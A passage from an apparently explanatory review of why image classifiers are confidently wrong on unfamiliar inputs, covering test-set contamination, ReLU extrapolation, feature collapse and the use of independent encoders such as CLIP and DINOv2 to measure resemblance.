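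Contamination, meaning known objects in test images that are supposed to be unfamiliar, also penalises better classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox (a large bat), a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background and was confident enough for the detector to accept the picture. An older ResNet-50 labelled the same picture a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence. The evaluation counts the transformer's result as a failure and the ResNet-50's as a success. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector supposedly got wrong contained known objects.

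In the Semantic Shift Benchmark, contamination weakened the measured link between similarity and errors, because the easy half has more contamination than the hard half. The opposite effect would have been plausible, since new classes from ImageNet's wider collection are both similar to the known ones and likely to overlap with them. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) used EVA02-L, a strong network, to compare the full sets with the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. The best FPR@95 on the full sets was 30.0% for easy classes and 33.1% for hard ones. On the cleaned samples it was 7.3% and 24.0%. The gap grew from 3 points to nearly 17, so contamination had hidden most of the difference. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the cleaned samples contain only 151 and 208 pictures and each figure comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best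 on that set.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a clean test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects). It has 5,879 photographs from 64 classes, all of which they checked by eye. Their best detector, a vision transformer scored by Mahalanobis distance, did well on average but very badly on some classes.

| New class | Share accepted as known | Known class the networks often confused it with |
|---|---|---|
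| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Doughnut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

Each of these looks like the known class beside it. But the table lists some of the worst failures, and almost any failure can be matched with a lookalike afterwards. A fairer test would choose the lookalike pairs first and then count the errors.

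The fur seal photographs are still informative, because they evidently contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave them to a second network, a transformer trained on ImageNet's larger list of classes, which includes fur seals. It labelled 92% of them correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

### Mislabelled photographs from inside ImageNet

Even a clean test set may differ from ImageNet in its cameras, framing or image quality, and a detector could exploit those differences. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for unfamiliar objects inside ImageNet itself. The people who first labelled its validation photographs made mistakes, and some of those photographs show objects outside the 1,000 classes. For example, a photograph of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, is labelled "electric ray".

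An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs. Its annotators marked 474 as belonging to no ImageNet class and another 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two experienced annotators examine all 2,597. For each photograph, the annotators had

- a description by GPT-5.4, a model that can interpret images,
- the results of a reverse image search,
- the original label,
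- the ImageNet classes that another model ranked as most similar, and
- a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one.

The two annotators worked independently. Where they disagreed, a third joined them, and they set the photograph aside unless all three agreed. A photograph entered the new test set only if the annotators could name the object and saw no object from an ImageNet class in it. Of the 2,597 photographs, 655 passed, 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The 655 photographs cover 522 different classes, and more than half of the photographs (358) show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed of dog or a nearly identical instrument.

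Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks trained on ImageNet labels, each with 21 detectors. They measured FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted at a threshold that admits 95% of known pictures. The lowest rate, 64.4%, came from DINOv3-7B, a large encoder trained on images without labels, with a linear layer trained on ImageNet and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The best result for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. With softmax confidence alone as the score, every network was confident enough to accept most of the unfamiliar photographs, between 70.5% and 85.8% depending on the network.

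The paper's abstract gives a lower floor of 51%, but for a different kind of system. SigLIP2-g matches images with text and had no special training on ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared each photograph with the names of the 1,000 known classes and about 24,600 other names, most of which GPT-5.4 had proposed as near relatives of the known classes. This gave an FPR@95 of 51.2%, which dropped to 6.0% when they instead used the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar classes. No real detector could have that list in advance, but the result shows that SigLIP2-g's embeddings separate most of these objects from the known ones.

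With EVA02-L, the best FPR@95 was 65.0% on the mislabelled photographs and 16.9% on NINCO. The small number of photographs adds less than 4 points of uncertainty, which is too little to explain the gap. The gap is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, because an object that people mistook for a known class probably shares many features with it.

Two other differences could contribute. The mislabelled photographs went through the same collection process as the known ones, so a detector can't use a change of source to tell them apart. Some of the easier detections in NINCO may depend on such a change. ImageNet's training photographs also went through that process and may contain the same mistakes. If several Denison barbs in the training set are labelled "electric ray", a network that confidently gives another one that label has learned to do so from those examples. Rozumnyi and colleagues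 do not report how often this happens.

Comparing photographs within the set avoids the first problem, because all 655 come from the same source. Across eight image-text models, softmax confidence accepted an average of 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other objects. The close relatives cause more errors, but the difference is far smaller than the difference between this set and NINCO.

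### Cases that do not fit a simple gradient

Some of the most confident mistakes involve things that hardly resemble the known classes. Winkens and colleagues show twelve of the worst errors of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. In ten of them, the class whose embeddings fitted best was "frog". The pictures included a rabbit, a lobster, two willow trees and a forest. The familiarity hypothesis predicts that a network will mistake a pickup truck for a truck, but it doesn't by itself explain mistaking a forest for a frog. One explanation could be that the frog photographs have green backgrounds. Frogs may also have unusually scattered embeddings, in which case many kinds of picture would fit the frog class under a density-based score.

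As the toy classifier showed, overall resemblance matters less than the features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier of cats and dogs might therefore confidently label even an aeroplane. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from vehicles without learning features that separate cats from dogs. How close a dog is to the training data thus depends on what the network had to learn as well as on how dogs look.

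The same class can also be easy for one network to detect and hard for another. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests on NINCO, a vision transformer did well on long-tailed silverfish, but a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) using the same kind of score failed to detect them. A fixed distance between silverfish and ImageNet can't explain both results.

Confidence also varies among synthetic images that don't look like ordinary photographs. One ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet had low confidence on plain black, white and grey images, and a detector using its softmax score rejected all of them. With the same score, the detector accepted 60.5% of the images in another set of simple synthetic patterns. When the detector used the Mahalanobis distance instead, it accepted every plain image, so whether these inputs count as familiar depends heavily on the score.

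### What else changes with distance

The tests on birds, insects, cars and aircraft are the most persuasive because they vary only the new classes and keep the network and known classes fixed. Low accuracy, too little training, or other features of the network alone therefore cannot explain a difference between near and far classes in these tests. But resemblance to the known classes was not assigned at random, and other properties of the new classes vary with it.

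An unseen warbler from a familiar genus, for example, probably lives in much the same places as the warblers in the training data, so its high score could come from the leaves around it instead of its plumage. The number of hops combines both kinds of resemblance. At larger distances, the subject, framing and background all change together, so it is even harder to tell which of them lowers the score.

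These measures also describe whole classes, but the familiarity hypothesis concerns the features in a single picture. Lang and colleagues note that an animal's sex and age can weaken the link between its place in the taxonomy and its appearance. A drab female may look more like a bird from another family than like her close relatives. An average over 297 species can therefore show that close relatives cause more errors without showing that the pictures with the most familiar features cause them.

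Separating these possibilities requires an intervention. One could edit an unseen bird's plumage without changing the leaves in the image, or train the network to rely less on features that related species share, as Lang and colleagues also tried.

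## What else can make a classifier confident about an unfamiliar input?

Under the familiarity hypothesis, a classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input because the input contains features of a known class. At least two other mechanisms can produce the same confidence. The logits can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, regardless of what the input shows. The encoder can also discard the information that distinguishes the input from the training data, which researchers call feature collapse.

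### Confidence that grows with distance

Many image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes such a network almost certain of its prediction.

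The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its value through unchanged. While no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

When a unit switches, $V$ and $a$ change, so the switches divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

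Now take an input $x$ and move outwards along the ray $\alpha x$ by increasing $\alpha$. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the lead of class $k$ over class $m$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_m(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_m)\cdot x + (a_k - a_m)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually leads all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax turns that growing lead into a probability that approaches one.

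A network with two hidden units and two classes shows this. Along one ray, the units are $h_1 = \max(0, \alpha)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 4 - \alpha)$. The cardinal logit is $0.5h_1$ and the blue jay logit is $0.2h_1 + h_2 + 1$.

| $\alpha$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Cardinal logit | Blue jay logit | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 | Blue jay | 0.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | Cardinal | 0.55 |
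| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Cardinal | 0.88 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cardinal | 0.993 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 9 | Cardinal | 0.99998 |

The second unit switches off at $\alpha = 4$, and from then on the cardinal's lead is $0.3\alpha - 1$. Engineers often reduce overconfidence by dividing all the logits by a constant called the temperature. Here that only delays the problem, because with a temperature of ten the network still reaches 0.99998, at $\alpha = 370$ instead of 40.

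The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling. It does not apply to inputs where two classes tie exactly for the fastest growth. It also requires each class to have a different row in $V$, and Hein and colleagues think almost any normally trained network meets this condition.

The result does not apply to some networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input separately, keeps the logits bounded. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because it rescales features with statistics from the training data, so a distant input can still produce enormous features. The result also does not apply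 to radial basis function (RBF) networks. Their logits are sums of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from each training point, and Hein and colleagues proved that these networks therefore give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

### How far can a photograph go?

Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so scaling can move a photograph only a limited distance along its ray. If its brightest value is 0.5, its pixel values can at most be doubled. The theorem therefore explains little about a classifier's confidence on an unseen warbler, whose photograph has the same range of pixel values as any other.

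Hein and colleagues tested this in practice by scaling up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, so the researchers also moved the values back into the permitted range. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. But these images are mostly saturated. When noise is multiplied by 28.1 and cut off at 1, only about 4% of its values lie below the maximum, so the image is nearly white. The theorem does not explain why a network would be confident about a nearly white image, so some other property of the network must be responsible.

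If extrapolation caused confident errors on ordinary photographs, removing it should remove many of those errors. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class whose logit is a positively weighted sum of squared features, so it outgrows the other logits far from the data. They train this class on 300,000 assorted images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that CIFAR-10 networks accept (FPR@95). The far inputs are noise multiplied by 10,000, and the valid images come from six test sets, two of which are noise.

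| Method | Far inputs accepted | Valid images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gaussian distributions fitted to the embeddings | 0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The Gaussian method completely solves the problem of distant inputs but still accepts over a third of the valid images. The two extra classes do about equally well on valid images, although only one has a guarantee for distant inputs. Their advantage on valid images seems to come from the 300,000 training images, and handling extremely distant inputs well adds little.

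Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every class on blurred noise, including the variants of each noise image that made the network most confident. Mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the minimum with ten classes. It fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose new classes look much more like the known ones. The training may just have taught the network to recognise noise-like images, so this doesn't prove that the confidence on CIFAR-100 has a different cause. But it shows that training can remove nearly all the confidence on noise without changing mean confidence on similar classes.

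### Drift towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite of Hein's result. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a single answer, close to the best one a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best answer is the share of each class among the training labels. A classifier trained on the same number of photographs of each of 100 species would drift towards 1% for each.

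They tested this on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unusual each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. For images, this classifier used features from a separate network. Its score runs from 0.5, when the two sets are indistinguishable, to 1, when the classifier separates them perfectly. Predictions came closer to the constant as this score rose.

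Kang and colleagues attribute this to features shrinking as they pass through the layers. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of training inputs mostly lie along them. The features of an unusual input line up less well, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers. This shrinkage builds up over several layers until the fixed offsets dominate the output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero to see what the offsets produce, the output was close to the predicted constant.

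This account is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, because in both, low confidence comes from weak activation of learned features. The evidence is mostly from changed conditions such as noise, rotation and sketches, where the correct label is still one the network learned, so it is only indirect evidence about new classes. For one of the eight datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the test reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice probably exaggerated the drift.

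This drift has exceptions. One network estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise added a familiar feature that strengthened the evidence for old age, even though it made the input less like a face. The drift also fails for inputs deliberately altered to look familiar to a network.

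Drift toward a constant answer can make a classifier confident when one class dominates its training data. Suppose 95% of the photographs used to train a skin classifier show harmless moles. The constant answer is then 95% "harmless", and a network that falls back on it will be confident about every unfamiliar image.

Both findings can be true because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep its direction and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change its direction while its size stays within normal bounds, and their theory assumes bounded inputs. That theory uses ReLU networks without offsets in the hidden layers. In these networks, multiplying the input by 100 also multiplies the final layer's weighted sum by 100. Suppose an odd-looking picture gives one of two classes a lead of only 0.1, which means a confidence of 0.52. Scaling the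 picture up by 100 raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. Valid photographs stay at the small end of this range of sizes, where a lack of familiar features can keep the confidence low.

### Differences the task never needed

The second explanation other than resemblance is "feature collapse", which does not require extreme inputs. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* to describe an encoder mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training inputs. They explain why training can encourage this with a problem that has two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the training data, both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive, apart from a little random error, so the best possible classifier ignores $x_2$.

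This classifier gives the same answer for the input (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), even though the second value in (1, 1000) is 1,000 standard deviations from anything in the training data. If its lead for the positive class is $4x_1$, its confidence is 0.98 on both. Any distance that uses only the features the classifier has kept is also the same for both.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what $x_2$ means. If the numbers are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a value of 1,000. If $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training labels fit both cases equally well, so they can't show which one applies.

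The same example shows how collapse differs from extrapolation. When the weight on $x_2$ is exactly zero, an unusual value of $x_2$ has no effect. Suppose instead that training leaves a small weight on it, so that the lead is $4x_1 - 0.01x_2$. This hardly affects ordinary inputs, but for (1, 1000) the lead is now −6, and the classifier picks the other class with a confidence of 0.998.

### Are the dogs really like cats?

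Li and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, showed collapse when it was tested on dogs. It labelled about 95% of the pictures from these three classes correctly. But when Li and colleagues plotted the two directions in which its embeddings vary most, the dogs' embeddings lay almost entirely on top of the cats'. This fits the earlier finding that the Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from the known classes. They report no confidence figures for the dogs, but the network should confidently label a dog as a cat if the dog's embedding lies in the middle of the cats' embeddings.

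Dogs look more like cats than like trucks to a person, and CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that some of the dogs and cats are impossible to tell apart at that size. But most must be distinguishable, because a ResNet-18 they trained on all ten classes reached 94.1% accuracy. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the test set. If they had looked identical, the model could have done no better than chance at telling them apart, so it would have got about half of those pictures wrong and its overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 90%.

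So the photographs contain differences that a ResNet-18 can learn. The network probably placed the dogs among the cats rather than the trucks because dogs resemble cats. It preserved so little of the difference between them because of its training task. Distances inside this network reflect both effects, so they can't show how close together an encoder trained on a different task would place dogs and cats.

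Even when the Mahalanobis score is poor, the embedding may still contain the difference in a few directions that hundreds of others obscure. To test this in networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both known and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector has no access to the unfamiliar pictures in advance, so this classifier's performance estimates the best possible result. It still made errors on difficult test sets, which suggests that some of the information is missing, although a more flexible classifier might have found more. But keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by an average of more than ten percentage points. In the vision transformers, the irrelevant directions explained almost the whole gap in performance between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

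Larger networks learn more of the missing features, though slowly. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a very large encoder trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. The linear classifier still fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of new classes.

### Forcing the encoder to keep distances

One remedy is to require that different inputs get different embeddings. A *bi-Lipschitz* constraint limits how much the encoder $f$ can shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs:

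$$c_1\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \;\le\; c_2\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The lower limit prevents collapse. If $c_1$ is 0.5, then (1, 0) and (1, 1000), which are 1,000 apart, must have embeddings at least 500 apart. The upper limit keeps the encoder smooth, so a tiny change in the picture can't move its embedding very far.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to achieve this with a training penalty. Their detector, DUQ, measures how far an embedding is from the centre of each known class, much like an RBF network. The penalty applies whenever a small change to the input changes the output too much or too little. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906 on the same test, so much of the gain only brought DUQ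 up to that level. The researchers call their explanation speculative, because the penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction around each input, and the encoder could still map inputs that differ in other directions to the same embedding.

Spectral normalisation needs less computation. It limits stretching by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch any vector. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, limit shrinking. If the layer's outputs before this addition are at most 0.9 times as far apart as its inputs, they can cancel at most 90% of the original distance, so at least 10% remains. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten such layers could in principle shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion.

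Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, combined this encoder with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. A Gaussian process can't detect an unfamiliar input if the encoder maps that input close to the training data. In separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, one earlier model of this kind had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. Another improved from 0.876 to 0.958. These comparisons also changed the network from a VGG-19 to a Wide ResNet, so the constraint may explain only part of the improvement.

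Later evidence is less encouraging. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) varied the strength of the constraint. If preserving distances is what helps, a stronger constraint should help more, at least up to a point. They found no strong link between its strength and how well the networks detected unfamiliar inputs. On rotated digits, a stronger penalty in DUQ was associated with worse estimates of which predictions were wrong (a correlation of −0.83). These tests used small networks on simple images, so the results may not apply to large networks.

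Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is measuring the distance between images by their pixels. Moving a photograph of a warbler a few pixels to the left can change most of its pixel values without changing the species, while a new species in front of the same leaves may differ only in a small patch. An encoder that preserves pixel distances preserves both kinds of change without distinguishing the one that matters. The one method whose estimates clearly improved with stronger regularisation, with a correlation of 0.76, trained the network to reconstruct the picture from its own features rather than using pixel distances. This encourages the encoder to keep information that the class labels don't require.

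## Which embedding should the two sets of inputs share?

Li and colleagues' network placed dogs among cats in its embedding, but the embedding can't show how much of that closeness is due to dogs resembling cats and how much to the network never having been trained to tell them apart. It is therefore circular to explain a classifier's confidence by closeness in its own embedding, because that closeness only shows that the classifier treats the inputs similarly, whether or not they resemble each other.

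Arithmetic alone ties closeness in this embedding to confidence. If $h$ is the embedding of a known picture and $h'$ that of an unfamiliar one, the lead of class $k$ over class $m$ can differ between them by at most

$$\lVert w_k - w_m\rVert \, \lVert h - h'\rVert$$

Suppose a classifier has two classes whose weight vectors are 2 apart, and the embeddings of a known bird and an unfamiliar bird are 0.5 apart. The birds' leads then differ by at most 1, whatever the birds look like. If the known bird has a lead of 6 and a confidence of 0.998, the unfamiliar bird has a lead of at least 5 and a confidence of at least 0.993.

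The classifier's embedding also changes from one training run to the next. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained one network design 50 times on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, changing only the random starting weights. They examined four of the runs using a nearest-neighbour test that rejects about 1% of noisy images like those in training. On the same simulated images without the noise, the test rejected 66%, 92%, 48% and 91% in the four runs, though the networks still labelled 91% to 99% of the noise-free images correctly. In the second run, accuracy was higher on the rejected images (91.7%) than on the accepted ones (83.2%). All four runs rejected every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise, so the instability seems to matter most for inputs at intermediate distances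 from the training data. The noise-free radar images show known classes under changed conditions, but the same problem could affect new classes.

A test of resemblance therefore needs a second embedding, from an encoder not trained on the classifier's task. Training inputs and unfamiliar inputs both go through this encoder, so each input has a position in both embeddings.

### Four combinations

Comparing the two positions helps to separate the explanations for a confident error.

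| Classifier's embedding | Independent embedding | Explanation it favours | What could also produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Real resemblance | Both encoders miss the same difference |
| Close | Far | Feature collapse | The independent encoder reacts to lighting or image quality |
| Far | Far | Extrapolation | One strong familiar feature in an otherwise strange picture |
| Far | Close | The classifier keeps a difference that the independent encoder drops | The classifier reacts to a trivial change |

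"Close" needs a definition that works in both embeddings. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared edited driving photographs with real ones using CLIP and DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. The two encoders ranked the editing methods consistently but gave different absolute distances, so a fixed cut-off would mean different things in each. Ruck and colleagues also measured the distances of real photographs they had held back. The same baseline works here, so an unseen bird counts as close if its distance to the training data is typical of new photographs of known species.

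The table does not show that resemblance caused the confident predictions, though it may explain them when an input is close to the training data in both embeddings. The shared content might be the leaves behind the bird, or a feature that doesn't affect the predicted class. The unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier was *not* confident are a useful comparison. If they are close in both embeddings just as often, closeness doesn't explain the confident predictions.

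If an input is close to the training data only in the classifier's embedding, this suggests that the classifier has discarded a difference (feature collapse), but familiar features can contribute to the same error. The red-capped bird from the toy classifier looks unlike a cardinal overall, but has the red plumage that the classifier relies on. An independent encoder measures overall resemblance, so it can show that the classifier ignored the rest of the bird, but not that the red plumage was unimportant.

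Distance in the independent embedding can also exaggerate how different two pictures look. Ruck and colleagues used image-editing models to turn daytime photographs into night scenes, and a jury of three AI models accepted 95.8% of the night scenes from the two best editors. Yet the distances for every editing method were 65 to 110 times those of real night photographs. They suspect that overall colour and brightness dominate these embeddings. They did not check the jury's verdicts against people's, so some of the distance may reflect flaws that the jury missed.

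If extrapolation explains a classifier's confidence on an input that is far from the training data in both embeddings, that confidence should come from large activations and grow as the input moves further out. Without testing these predictions, we can't rule out other explanations. For example, a classifier trained mostly on one class may be defaulting to that class.

In the remaining case, the inputs are far apart only in the classifier's embedding. For example, a species classifier may have learned to separate two warblers that differ in one wing bar, while a general encoder gives them nearly the same embedding. Something like the missing noise in the radar images could also produce this case, though Rainey and colleagues used no independent encoder to check. If the classifier is confident anyway, the difference may lie in features that its last layer does not use. Rabinowitz and colleagues'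 unknown pictures fit this description, since their embeddings were clearly unlike those of the known class but their top logit was almost the same.

### Measuring overlap with a linear probe

Two sets of embeddings can be close without overlapping, like two sheets of paper held a millimetre apart. A distance that combines hundreds of features may miss a small, consistent gap. Li and colleagues' linear probe, a linear classifier trained to tell known pictures from unfamiliar ones, can detect such a gap.

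Li and colleagues used the probe to divide the errors of the Mahalanobis distance into three parts. They measured the overlap between the two sets as 1 minus the probe's AUROC on pictures it had not seen in training. To measure the effect of irrelevant features, they found the directions in which the combined known and unfamiliar embeddings vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. They attributed the improvement over using every direction to removing irrelevant features, and the remaining error to other causes.

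Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.70 with all the features and 0.82 with the best directions, while the probe reaches 0.94. Of the total error of 0.30, overlap then accounts for 0.06, irrelevant features for 0.12, and other causes for 0.12. Someone who looked only at the 0.70 would greatly overestimate how much the two sets overlap.

Dropping irrelevant directions also helped a lot in Li and colleagues' real networks, so a poor distance score is weak evidence that two sets share the same features. But the probe's remaining errors with DINOv2 showed that some overlap is real.

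The useful directions depend on the unfamiliar pictures. For a small vision transformer, Li and colleagues chose 32 directions using ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. These directions improved detection of ImageNet-OOD pictures but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably worse. No single set of directions seems to measure resemblance in general. A researcher who chooses directions after seeing the unfamiliar inputs can make those inputs look further from the training data than directions chosen in advance would.

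The probe can miss differences that a more flexible classifier might find, and it can also find differences that aren't there if it is trained on too few pictures. If each embedding has 768 numbers, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 769 pictures, no matter how they are split into two groups, so the score has to come from pictures the probe wasn't trained on.

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the pictures show. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on embeddings from 47 encoders to predict how each picture had been processed. With CLIP and similar encoders, the classifiers could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with over 80% accuracy. If the known birds come from one website and the unseen birds from another that compresses its files more,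 a probe could separate the two sets by compression alone. To check for this, one can train the same probe to separate pictures of known species by website. If it succeeds, its success on the unseen species is not good evidence of a difference between the birds.

### Different encoders keep different details

An encoder's training affects which differences its embedding keeps. Because CLIP learns from captions, its training does little to preserve details that captions rarely mention. DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, partly by matching different views of the same picture.

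*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search through ImageNet and another large collection for picture pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) The researchers called these "CLIP-blind pairs" and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences within 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly, so the differences are easy to see.

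The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, number, colour, viewpoint and the presence of a particular feature. They then tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each kind, asking each model to match two pictures with two descriptions. The best model matched 39.3% of the pairs correctly. Larger models and more training data helped only with differences in colour and in an object's state. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that making CLIP's embeddings more like DINOv2's raised accuracy on such pairs by only two to three percentage points.

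For a bird classifier, some of these differences matter more than others. Two photographs of one warbler facing opposite directions should count as similar, but a missing wing bar may be the only visible difference between two species. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) reports a closer parallel, in which DINOv2 separated some groups in ImageNet photographs of dog breeds that CLIP did not. An unseen breed could therefore be close to a known one in CLIP but not in DINOv2.

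This does not make DINOv2 the better encoder overall, because the search for CLIP-blind pairs included only pictures that CLIP places together and DINOv2 separates, so it could not find DINOv2's failures. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) describes DINOv2 as strong on differences between categories but weak on many attributes that people mention in captions. DINOv2 passed the study's screening test for only three of 15 attributes: whether something is alive, its real-world size, and whether one could move through it.

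A second encoder is a useful check only if it was trained differently from the first. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reported that two CLIP models of different sizes gave strongly correlated nearest-neighbour similarities between ImageNet's training pictures and six test sets. The researchers took this to mean that their choice of model mattered little, but two CLIP models could also agree because both miss the same differences between images. CLIP and DINOv2 make a better pair, and closeness in both is stronger evidence of resemblance than closeness in either one alone.

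### Should the best predictor of errors win?

One option is to choose the encoder whose distances best predict the classifier's mistakes. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) compared six encoders this way in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*. For each test picture, they measured embedding density, the number of ImageNet training pictures within a set distance in the encoder's embedding, and accepted the classifier's label only if the density was high enough. They scored each encoder from 0, if discarding low-density pictures did not improve accuracy, to 1, if the remaining labels were always correct.

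In Kazanskii and Kasianov's tests on newer photographs of ImageNet classes, a medium-sized DINOv2 scored highest for all six classifiers, from 0.379 to 0.449. MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet labels, scored lowest, from 0.169 to 0.220. DINOv2 led the next-best encoder by at most 0.041, which is less than the variation in its own scores between groups of classes. Combining several encoders did worse than DINOv2 alone, though Kazanskii and Kasianov tried only a simple way of combining them.

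They credit DINOv2's advantage mainly to its 142 million training pictures. An older DINO encoder with the same number of features, trained only on ImageNet, scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower. But the two encoders also differ in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

These results concern known classes, where an unusual photograph is more likely to get a wrong label. With new classes, every label the classifier can give is wrong, and the familiarity hypothesis predicts more confidence on inputs *closer* to the training data. An encoder whose distances predict errors on known classes may therefore not predict confident errors on new ones. Choosing an encoder because it does predict them would make the test circular again, since the test is meant to find out whether distance and confident errors are linked. Researchers should choose the encoder on other grounds,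 before anyone looks at the classifier's errors.

### Human judgements as a yardstick

People's judgements of similarity don't depend on the classifier, so they offer another way to choose the embedding. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, compared eight trained encoders, an untrained network and raw pixels with three sets of human data. In THINGS, people chose the odd one out of three objects. ImageNet-HSJ contains similarity judgements for ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR-10H records how uncertain people were when labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. Vera turned each set into distances between pairs of classes and used a correlation to measure how similarly the encoders ranked those pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

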